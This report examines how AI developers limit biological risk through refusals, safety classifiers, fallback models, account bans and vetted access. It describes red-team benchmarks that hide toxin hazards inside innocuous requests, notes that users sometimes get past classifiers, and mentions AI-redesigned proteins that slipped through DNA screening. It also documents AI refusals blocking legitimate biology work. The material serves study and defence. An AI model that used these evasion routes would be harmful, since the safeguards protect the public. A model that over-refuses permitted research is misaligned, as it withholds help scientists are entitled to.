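# Refusals and access controls: what AI developers can and cannot do about biological risk

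## From an AI answer to a laboratory harm: accidents, misuse and who controls each step

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about laboratory biology. A researcher can ask why her cells keep dying or how to fix a protocol that no longer works, and someone who wants to build a weapon can ask many of the same questions. Developers have two main ways of dealing with this. The first is refusal, in which developers train the model to decline a request or a filter outside the model blocks it. The second is managed access, in which only customers who meet stated conditions get a given capability.

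Refusals and access controls act on an exchange between a customer and a computer service. Biological harm happens in a laboratory, where other parties control most of the safety measures. How much a developer can do about biological risk therefore depends on the kind of harm and on the steps between the AI's answer and that harm.

### Accidents and misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of biological knowledge or materials to cause harm. An accident is an unintended infection, exposure or release arising from work that is not meant to cause harm. Biosafety is the management of accidents, errors and other unintended harms in work with biological agents, such as bacteria, viruses and toxins. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft, diversion and deliberate misuse of those agents and of knowledge about them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,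 2026) makes a similar distinction between deliberate or unauthorised acts and accidental harm from legitimate research.

Other definitions are looser. The glossary of the WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines misuse as any illegitimate or inappropriate use of material or information that departs from established protocols. Read literally, this includes a technician who fails to wear gloves. The glossary also counts a theft caused by negligence as an accident. These definitions suit a manual for laboratory managers, who have to deal with all such incidents. They are less useful for working out what a software company can prevent, since much of that depends on what the customer intends.

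On 18 September 2009, a hospital notified the Chicago Department of Public Health of a suspected fatal case of plague. *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain*, a report from the US public health agency CDC, describes the patient as a university researcher whose group had been working with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium. CDC advised people who work with any potential pathogen to always follow standard practices such as wearing gloves and protective eyewear. This was an accident, and it would still be one if the cause were carelessness, because a worker who skips the gloves is breaking a rule but isn't trying to infect anybody.

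In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from a military microbiology facility. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone between the facility and the southern city limit, and livestock had died further out along the same line. The zone lay parallel to the wind that blew shortly before the outbreak. *Matthew Meselson*, Brickley's profile of the lead investigator, recounts that the Soviet government was developing biological weapons at the facility in violation of an international agreement. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of the civilian part of the weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.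 At least 66 people died, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch.

The Sverdlovsk leak fits neither definition. The work was preparation for misuse, but nobody chose to release the spores, and the missing filter was a clear biosafety failure. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, associates laboratory accidents with illicit weapons programmes as well as with legitimate research. That grouping is reasonable for counting how often containment fails, but less useful for judging what an AI developer can do. If denying help to a weapons project works, it prevents the project's leaks as well as its attacks. Denying help to the Chicago laboratory would have prevented the infection only by preventing the research. When judging what a developer can do, this report therefore counts a leak from a weapons project as misuse and uses "accident"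 in its narrower sense.

The distinction between accidents and misuse depends on intent, not on the size of the harm. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that a few areas of life science can expose the public to high-consequence pathogens through either laboratory accidents or misuse. The distinction also doesn't separate precautions very well. A locked freezer with an accurate inventory keeps both thieves and untrained people away from dangerous stocks. WHO treats biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum, and both include access restriction, inventory control, training and decontamination.

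### Control, influence and contribution

A party has direct control over an act when it can itself stop or change that act. For example, a developer that blocks an answer directly controls the answer, and a laboratory head who locks a cabinet directly controls what happens inside it.

Conditional influence is weaker. A party has it when it can only set terms on something the actor wants, and the actor can always decline. For instance, GovAI proposes that laboratories be required to show biosafety certification before they get managed access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. A developer that adopted this proposal would still have no control over a laboratory's ventilation, but it would give laboratories that wanted the model a reason to get certified. Insurers and funders can exert the same sort of pressure.

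Contributing to an outcome differs from both because it means helping to cause the outcome, not having power over it. Someone who publishes a protocol contributes to every experiment that follows it but cannot stop any of them. The same is largely true of a developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 state-of-the-art AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Once copies of such a tool are circulating, its developer cannot stop people from using them by blocking an exchange or closing an account. The developer may still bear some responsibility for what people do with those copies, but that question is separate from who can step in.

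### One request, followed to the end

Suppose a virologist is culturing a virus that used to grow well in a certain cell line but now barely grows. She describes the problem to an AI model and asks what to change in her protocol.

The developer can block a user's question by closing her account or by running her text past a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model replies. Her employer could bar the service from its computers, but not from her phone. Deciding whether to block the question is awkward because it is so ordinary. A person growing a vaccine strain and a person growing something more dangerous may well describe the same sick cells.

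The developer also controls whether the model answers, and the answer may be useful. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of specialised troubleshooting questions, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. They add that a benchmark score does not establish that a model can guide someone through a whole experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for a similar finding outside the test setting, that general-purpose models can supply laboratory instructions and experimental troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

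The virologist next needs materials such as fresh cells, growth medium and perhaps a length of synthetic DNA, and the supplier can decline the order. DNA synthesis matters most because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, and Chan and colleagues call it a critical control point for that reason. But screening can miss dangerous sequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes work from late 2025 in which researchers used AI protein design tools to redesign dangerous proteins. The proteins kept their function, but most commercial screening programs failed to detect the new genetic sequences. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, screening is also not mandatory across the whole private market in the United States. Even perfect screening only checks a sequence against a list of known hazards and does not assess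 the buyer's laboratory technique. If the virologist already has her virus, she may not need to order anything that a supplier would screen.

In the laboratory, control passes to the institution that employs the virologist. She, or whoever leads the project, works under a biosafety officer and an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews hazardous work and can withhold approval. The outcome also depends on hands-on skills that are hard to convey in text. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a procedure for making viruses from genetic material. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it helped them get modestly further. Those models are now more than a year old, and according to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, such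 studies overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. The virologist is not a novice, and for her a good answer may simply mean that the culture works and the laboratory holds more live virus than before.

Containment is the equipment, rooms and procedures that keep an agent such as that virus away from workers and the public. American laboratories use four biosafety levels of containment, each building on the one below. BSL-1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and people may work with them on an open bench in coats and gloves. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk and adds self-closing doors and a safety cabinet for anything that might splash or form an aerosol. BSL-3 is for agents that can travel through the air and kill, so all work takes place in cabinets, air flows only inward and staff enter through two interlocked doors. BSL-4 is for life-threatening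 airborne agents that no vaccine or therapy can counter. It requires an isolated zone or a separate building, and staff use either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, as ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* (from the US agency for health emergencies) explains.

A biosafety level applies to the project as well as the building. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, the lead researcher, the institution's biosafety professionals and its committee choose the level together, based on how the agent spreads, how much of it causes disease, what procedures the work involves and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. If the AI model advised the virologist to spin her samples faster or grow ten times the volume, that assessment might need to be repeated, and only people inside the institution would be in a position to notice.

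There may be a regulator above the committee. WHO recommends two tiers of oversight, with the committee first and then a national authority that keeps inventories of restricted material. The force of this oversight varies widely and depends on laboratory law. The main American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory by its own description. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, finds that US research oversight works primarily through federal funding, which leaves gaps in privately funded work. Some people work outside any institution. GovAI uses the term "grey zone actors" for under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and new entrants who work with dangerous materials at or beyond the margins of standard oversight, with benign or ambiguous intent. If one of them sends the virologist's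 question, there may be no committee or equivalent to oversee the work.

Waste left after an experiment is easy to forget, but used medium and plates can hold live virus until someone puts them through an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser) or an incinerator. Laboratories from BSL-2 upwards must have access to such equipment, and WHO counts waste-handling areas as part of the laboratory for this purpose. The host institution directly controls this step too.

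If virus escapes through an exhaust duct, a drain or a worker who goes home infected, it is too late for anyone in the chain to prevent the release. The institution and the public health authorities can only respond, by isolating, treating and decontaminating. How well that works depends heavily on whether anyone notices the release and reports it.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical steps to an attack as a "biorisk chain". A malicious or misguided intention leads to an idea, the idea to data such as a genome, and the data to a live agent, which someone must then culture, test and disperse. The paper's conclusion that the models of the day posed no immediate risk is now dated. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with the internet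 alone. Peppin and colleagues' point that information comes early in the chain, and that an attacker who has it must still complete every later stage, has held up better. An accident can skip most of those stages, because a virologist already has the virus and one splash may be enough to infect her, even though she has no intention of releasing it.

Automation is starting to combine some of these steps. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write a protocol, translate it into robot instructions, watch for procedural errors and carry out routine cell culture about as well as people do by hand. In a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and machines perform them, little separates the model's answer from the bench work. A developer that can block the answer can therefore also halt the experiment, at least while the laboratory depends on its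 service, but it still doesn't control physical safeguards such as the exhaust filter.

### Where the developer's control ends

A developer that runs its own service directly controls the question and the answer, as well as who may become a customer and on what terms. It can deny a customer access to the model, but the threat of doing so gives it at most conditional influence over what happens afterwards at the bench, in the cabinet or in the waste room. The institution directly controls those places, as does a regulator in some countries and for some agents.

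Developers have largely placed their biological safeguards at the steps they directly control, and have aimed them at misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published a taxonomy of safeguards intended to reduce the risk of biological misuse arising from access to frontier models. The law only partly explains this focus, which is largely the companies' own choice. The Belfer Center describes American safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. Is this focus right, given that the same answers also go to people like the virologist, whose risk lies almost entirely in steps that someone else, or no one, controls?

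## How developers screen, refuse and cut off requests

When the virologist asks about her sick cells, the model may refuse because it was trained to, or a safety classifier may block her question or the model's answer. The service may then pass the question to a weaker model, and staff may later review her account and close it. All of these safeguards work on text and on what the company knows about the account, so the company learns about her laboratory only if somebody describes it in writing.

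### How the safeguards work

Developers build some refusals into the model during training. They give it example requests with the responses they prefer, and adjust its parameters until it tends to decline requests they consider harmful. This does not guarantee that it will refuse every time. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, ran biology tasks three times each on a range of models and found that refusals were inconsistent from run to run. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found that nine of 18 leading models hedged on the most sensitive protein-design questions but still helped.

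A safety classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can rewrite and retrain it after the model has gone on sale. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, starts with a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, for what content to allow and what to block. It develops training data from those rules, trains the classifier on the data and checks the result, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A classifier can wrongly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let through one it should have blocked (a miss). A more cautious setting reduces misses but increases false positives. To reduce both at once, the developer has to make the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from those it should block.

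The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models check everything the model reads, including stored memory, uploaded files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A paper the virologist attaches could therefore trigger a block even if her own words would not. Determined users can sometimes get past classifiers. Anthropic thinks this is probably impossible to prevent completely, so it aims to make such attempts slow and difficult enough to detect before anyone can use them widely.

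When a classifier fires, the service can refuse outright or fall back to a less capable model. By default, Anthropic's own apps rerun the request on a model from the Opus line, tell the user about the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Business customers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

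Fallback withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. If the weaker model can solve the virologist's problem, she loses very little, and so would someone with worse motives. The protection also changes whenever the developer changes the fallback model. Blocked biology requests on Fable 5 used to go to Opus 4.8 and now go to Opus 5. Both Opus models have their own safeguards, so a request blocked on Fable 5 can be blocked again by the fallback model.

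Staff review comes later and draws on a longer record. Some patterns show up only across many requests, so a company has to keep conversations for a while to find them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement with Fable 5 for this reason, but has since loosened it for some business customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system in which customers store the records on their own infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system arrives, eligible customers can use the model with no retention.

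If reviewers find a breach of the rules, they can ban the account, warn other AI companies and pass information to the authorities. Anthropic has also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked login details. But a ban applies to an account, which several people may share. Anthropic's investigators found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### Claude Fable 5

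Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

One test illustrated the second concern. Anthropic asked several AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The variants came from Dyno Therapeutics, which had not published them, so the models could not have looked up the results. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but those in the same class as Fable 5 outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design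 a dangerous virus. It also said that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the models could design a virus. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that only a short list of weapons questions matters.

Anthropic expected the broad block to catch many harmless requests. It said the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It also reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but that figure covers all users, including programmers who never asked about biology. Most of a biologist's requests about her subject would have triggered a fallback.

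In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic said this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now get an answer from Fable 5 much more often, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical tasks.

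The 85% is Anthropic's own figure from its own testing, and its meaning depends on which requests it covers. The August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two statements could both be true if most of the original fallbacks came from everyday questions, which seems plausible for a consumer product. In that case the number of fallbacks could drop by 85% while a professional virologist noticed almost no change. For misses, Anthropic gave a looser assurance, that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. (Dual-use work is work that could serve either good or harmful ends.)

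Requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still largely fall back to another model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology or drug development. The virologist would probably get her answer from Opus 5. That would be a false positive in the ordinary sense, because her request is harmless, but Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on something outside its intended scope, and virology is within that scope. This helps explain how the company can report that biology is among the areas with its lowest false-positive rates while still turning working biologists away from its best model.

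This arrangement continued after the original model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards that still intervene in Fable and a Mythos version that vetted life scientists can apply to use. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it also offers vetted institutions fuller answers.

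### What current refusals catch

A model that refused every request would block all the dangerous ones but be useless, so counting refusals does not show whether a safeguard works. BioSecBench-Refusal, published in July 2026, therefore includes both 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are invented scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks.

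In one pair of examples, the routine task is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The red-team task is a request for help producing and purifying a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The protein is toxic, but the only way to discover this is to analyse the sequence.

Wintermute and colleagues compared how often AI models refuse routine biology tasks and red-team tasks, which conceal a hazard. They tested 16 configurations, each combining one of ten models with a software harness that lets the model open files and run tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so their refusals did not track the hazard. The difference widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from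 BSL-1 to BSL-3.

Configurations that refused more requests in one set also refused more in the other, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of the requests triggered the refusals in both sets. Most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

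The test's design may explain some of this result. The routine tasks often contain words like "pathogen" or "toxin", while the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs, so a filter that responds to vocabulary was bound to do badly. The benchmark is good evidence that wording can mislead current filters, but much weaker evidence about how many dangerous requests get through in practice, because real users may be less careful with their words than the specialists were.

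Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe either. They describe refusing one as a sign of strictness, and say each developer may reasonably set its own threshold, although a developer that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the work. They also argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct, since a consumer chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists should behave differently. They did not test Fable 5.

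The people behind the benchmark also have a stake in the result. Patrick Boyle, one of its two corresponding authors, works at the biotechnology company American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes him on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." That calls for some caution about the choice of tasks, but it doesn't account for the low refusal rates on concealed toxins, which ought to worry someone who wants stricter safeguards.

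Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will do better if they can reason about the biology before deciding. To test this, they asked the models to judge whether each task should go ahead instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to perform them. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4% when asked to do the work. On these numbers, asking for a judgement made GPT-5.5 more likely to reject tasks, but it isn't clear that it became better at telling red-team tasks from routine ones. Filters blocked so many requests that few real decisions were left to compare, so a larger sample could change this result.

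### Refusing by intent and refusing by hazard

Developers can refuse biology requests by apparent intent, blocking people who seem to want to cause harm, or by hazard, blocking work that could do great damage in the wrong hands, whoever is asking. Either policy would block someone who announces a plan to poison a city. Refusing by hazard would also block a vaccine researcher who works with a deadly virus, but it would allow a routine question about cell culture from someone who seems to have bad intentions.

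RefusalBench comes close to measuring how much a model's refusals depend on the hazard of a request. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design questions. Only the target changes within each set. One set asks for a protein that binds to a common human protein, then one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then one that binds to a staphylococcal toxin on the US government's list of tightly regulated agents. None of the requests shows any sign of bad intent, so a model that refused based on intent would treat all three alike, while one that refused based on hazard would become stricter from the first to the last.

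Refusal rates on identical questions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the study's 19 models. Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to score how well each model's refusals separated the riskier targets from the harmless ones. J is the share of riskier targets correctly flagged minus the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use targets, so a model can evidently become stricter without becoming more selective.

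Even a high score on this measure is open to dispute, because it can't be interpreted until someone has chosen a refusal policy. Weidener and colleagues treat all their main questions as legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin may be a step towards a treatment. Refusing to help design such a protein is correct if the developer refuses requests based on how hazardous the subject is, but a mistake if it refuses based on the user's intent.

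Models can sometimes work out a hidden purpose from what a task would achieve. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task that amounts to evading the screening of DNA orders, with a prompt written to conceal the malicious aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. On another of its tasks, which involved a liquid-handling robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused, and it did so rarely. These results are consistent with those of BioSecBench-Refusal if refusal depends on where the clue to the purpose lies. The screening task itself was suspicious, whereas a request to produce an unnamed protein looks innocent until someone examines the data.

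The biological section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that real cases are harder. It describes five research efforts that used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The company banned the accounts but withheld the names of the institutions, because the people involved were working scientists and it did not claim that they intended harm.

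| Research | What the safeguards did | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A classifier blocked the requests | The work could support vaccines, but a military institute was to carry it out |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off the stronger models, and two weak ones helped with planning and analysis | The results could help identify dangerous natural strains or create new ones |
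| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour | The same knowledge could help weaken a virus or strengthen one |
| A catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them | The work went ahead largely unimpeded | The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the targets were paralytic |
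| Computer redesign of several toxins for a national programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded | The researcher described mostly medical aims but had Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to make dangerous viruses worse, so they blocked the chikungunya and bird flu projects without anyone having to establish what the scientists wanted. Apparent purpose did affect the outcome in the orthopoxvirus case, where the application's explicit focus on weakening the virus counted in its favour. The toxin projects got through because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects were expert work on new compounds.

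In the two toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the users had broken the rules on where Claude is available. A company can check whether someone has broken such a rule without deciding whether they are building a weapon. The chikungunya case involved a judgement about purpose, because the link to a military institute helped prompt an investigation. That link is only weak evidence of intent, since military institutes also do defensive research.

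Scientists could answer every question about their work honestly while unknowingly helping to build a weapon. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that its models' most powerful biological capabilities should go only to vetted users.

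This conclusion needs some caution. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, left out the details that would let outsiders verify them, and sells the vetted access that it recommends. When it searched less selectively, examining 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved Fable 5, so they don't test its broader block. Still, the report includes facts that are awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more credible. The operator behind the chikungunya requests returned within days of being banned, and Claude later gave editorial help on outputs from the same research.

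### What a request leaves out

Intent is difficult to read from text, but a user with bad intentions may reveal them by accident. A request often contains no evidence of the laboratory's quality. Suppose that 100 laboratories are culturing the virologist's virus and that five of them have a faulty safety cabinet. If all 100 run into the same problem with their cells, they may well describe it in the same words. In that case, after reading the questions, the developer would still put the chance that any one of them came from a laboratory with a faulty cabinet at five in 100.

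A classifier can use a message to tell safe laboratories from unsafe ones only if one group is more likely to send it. If both are equally likely to send it, the classifier can only answer everyone or refuse everyone, however well the developer has trained it. If five in 100 laboratories had faulty biosafety cabinets, refusing everyone would withhold help from the 95 sound laboratories, and the other five would still have faulty cabinets. Refusing only requests about dangerous agents would target work where an accident would be worse, but it would still treat careful and careless laboratories alike.

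The text of a request sometimes reveals a danger, as when a user mentions that he is working in his garage or that an airflow alarm keeps sounding. An attached file may reveal a danger that the user doesn't know about. For example, a technician who has picked up the wrong sequence file could innocently send the red-team request to produce a toxin, and a model that recognised the protein could warn her. The model can analyse the information about the agent in her request, but it can't tell from the text whether she has a working biosafety cabinet or knows how to use one.

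A user's questions may also reveal inexperience, since beginners tend to ask simpler ones. But students in excellent laboratories ask simple questions too, and Anthropic's August revision deliberately made it easier to ask about elementary biology. That change makes sense for preventing misuse, where the main worry is expert help with dangerous work. For accidents, a basic question from someone who already has a live pathogen in the lab may be more worrying than a sophisticated one from a specialist, but the classifier cannot reliably detect whether a user has a pathogen.

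The bird flu case shows that a company can learn a lot about a user without learning how well the user's laboratory contains its samples. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic could tell that the institutional setting was credible and that the group probably had physical samples of the virus, and it noted that such research could lead to serious laboratory accidents. Its account does not describe the containment around those samples. The ban cut off the researcher's access to Claude, as it would have for a group with perfect containment.

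## How developers vet customers and limit access

A developer that cannot tell from a question whether the user means harm can check the user instead. This is the idea behind managed access, which companies usually call "trusted access". *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for moving from inspecting content to verifying users, because predicting what a biological sequence will do is still difficult. The paper bases its approach on banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify a customer's identity and turn away anyone under sanctions before providing a service. Banks then monitor what the customer does.

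The comparison with banks works better for misuse than for accidents. Laundered money passes through the bank, so the bank handles the transaction it is trying to stop. An AI company sees only a conversation about an experiment that happens somewhere else. It may still notice that an applicant has given a false name, or that a cancer laboratory has started asking about anthrax. But it could miss a broken safety cabinet at a laboratory that gives its real name, has an honest purpose and asks ordinary questions.

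### From application to revocation

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposes a general design for managed access. The design is meant for specialised tools, such as programs that predict how proteins interact, but most of its steps also apply to general-purpose models.

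The developer first rates the tool by how much it could help someone cause harm. A tool gets a higher rating if its developer trained it on new experimental data, it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across many kinds of organism. The developer then decides how much of the tool to hand over. Someone who downloads the whole tool can alter it, share it and remove its safeguards. With hosted access, the tool stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests, so the developer can monitor what they do and end their access. Carter and Butchello therefore allow looser checks for hosted access.

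| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full tool | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
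| 4 (high) | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate only after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that the user also has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call or check a government identity card, then look for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer checks the plans, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the work.

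For the two higher levels, Carter and Butchello want licences that forbid approved users to pass the tool on. Developers of hosted tools can also monitor the number and pattern of requests, ask unusually heavy users for more evidence, and follow up or refuse when something looks wrong. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped. They based their framework on interviews and a workshop, not on a trial of whether the checks stop dishonest applicants.

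Companies that sell synthetic DNA go further than the strictest level of this framework. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin sequence, they often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Their stricter checks make some sense, since they ship a physical molecule. Carter and Butchello add that AI tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight to guard against accidental as well as deliberate misuse.

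### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI relies more on vetting for GPT-Rosalind, its model series for biology and drug discovery, than for its ordinary models. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the June version by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, in the life sciences. OpenAI trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not run automated monitors that block risky answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI describes trusted access as the primary safeguard.

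The virologist with the sick cells could get access to the model only if her employer applied. OpenAI would check whether the employer had a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance of its research and operations, and the ability to control who used the model. Unless the employer was a government body, OpenAI would also run business verification and compliance checks to confirm that the applicant was authentic. Select government bodies have a separate route for approved work in areas such as biodefence and public health.

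If OpenAI approved the application, the employer would have to admit only users with a legitimate need, give each of them only the access the job required, guard against misuse by its own staff, and remove people who no longer needed the model. The virologist could then get an immediate answer to her question, whereas a classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 would probably have passed the question to a weaker model.

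OpenAI does its checking afterwards. It uses automated classifiers, information about the account and the organisation, and sometimes specialist reviewers to look for signs of weapons work, unauthorised access or use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. Knowing that purpose helps reviewers judge intent. A question about growing a virus is ambiguous when it comes from a stranger, but a reviewer can compare a customer's question with the project the customer described. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for more information, narrow the customer's access, require the customer to fix security or governance problems, or revoke access, though the user may already have read the answer by then.

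Approval may benefit the virologist mainly because the model will answer, rather than because it is more capable. On a test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3%, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. On a separate test of virology troubleshooting, it scored 51.2%, slightly below GPT-5.5 at 53.7%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to produce its answers, scored 55.3%. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, so it expected the model to score below GPT-5.5 Pro on this test.

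With no filter blocking answers in real time, a mistake in vetting matters more. An employee with a plausible project, or a thief with an employee's password, would face only the model's refusals and a later review. As the tests of concealed hazards showed, models often miss dangers that a request doesn't state. This helps explain why OpenAI emphasizes insiders and login details so much. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but the system card contains no measurements of how well the vetting works, such as how many unsuitable applicants it turned away.

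When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it offered it only to qualifying business customers in the United States. On 11 September, in an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI announced that the series was leaving research preview and that eligible organisations anywhere in the world could use it. These organisations also get newer Rosalind models as OpenAI releases them, and they have paid published prices since 5 October.

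OpenAI has a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers promise that their answers are true, that they will report material changes, and that they will use this access only for the work in their approved application. OpenAI can suspend or end their access without a refund.

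### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic also reserves its fullest biology help for vetted users. They get Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards, rather than a separate biology model. Fable remains closed to most professional biology. Anthropic developed its biology access programme in partnership with the US government. In early September 2026 the programme was invite-only and offered reduced biology safeguards, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide to the models.

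Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default. Eligible customers of its cybersecurity programme can keep an existing exemption from this for now, but the published terms for Mythos 5.2 do not extend it to life scientists.

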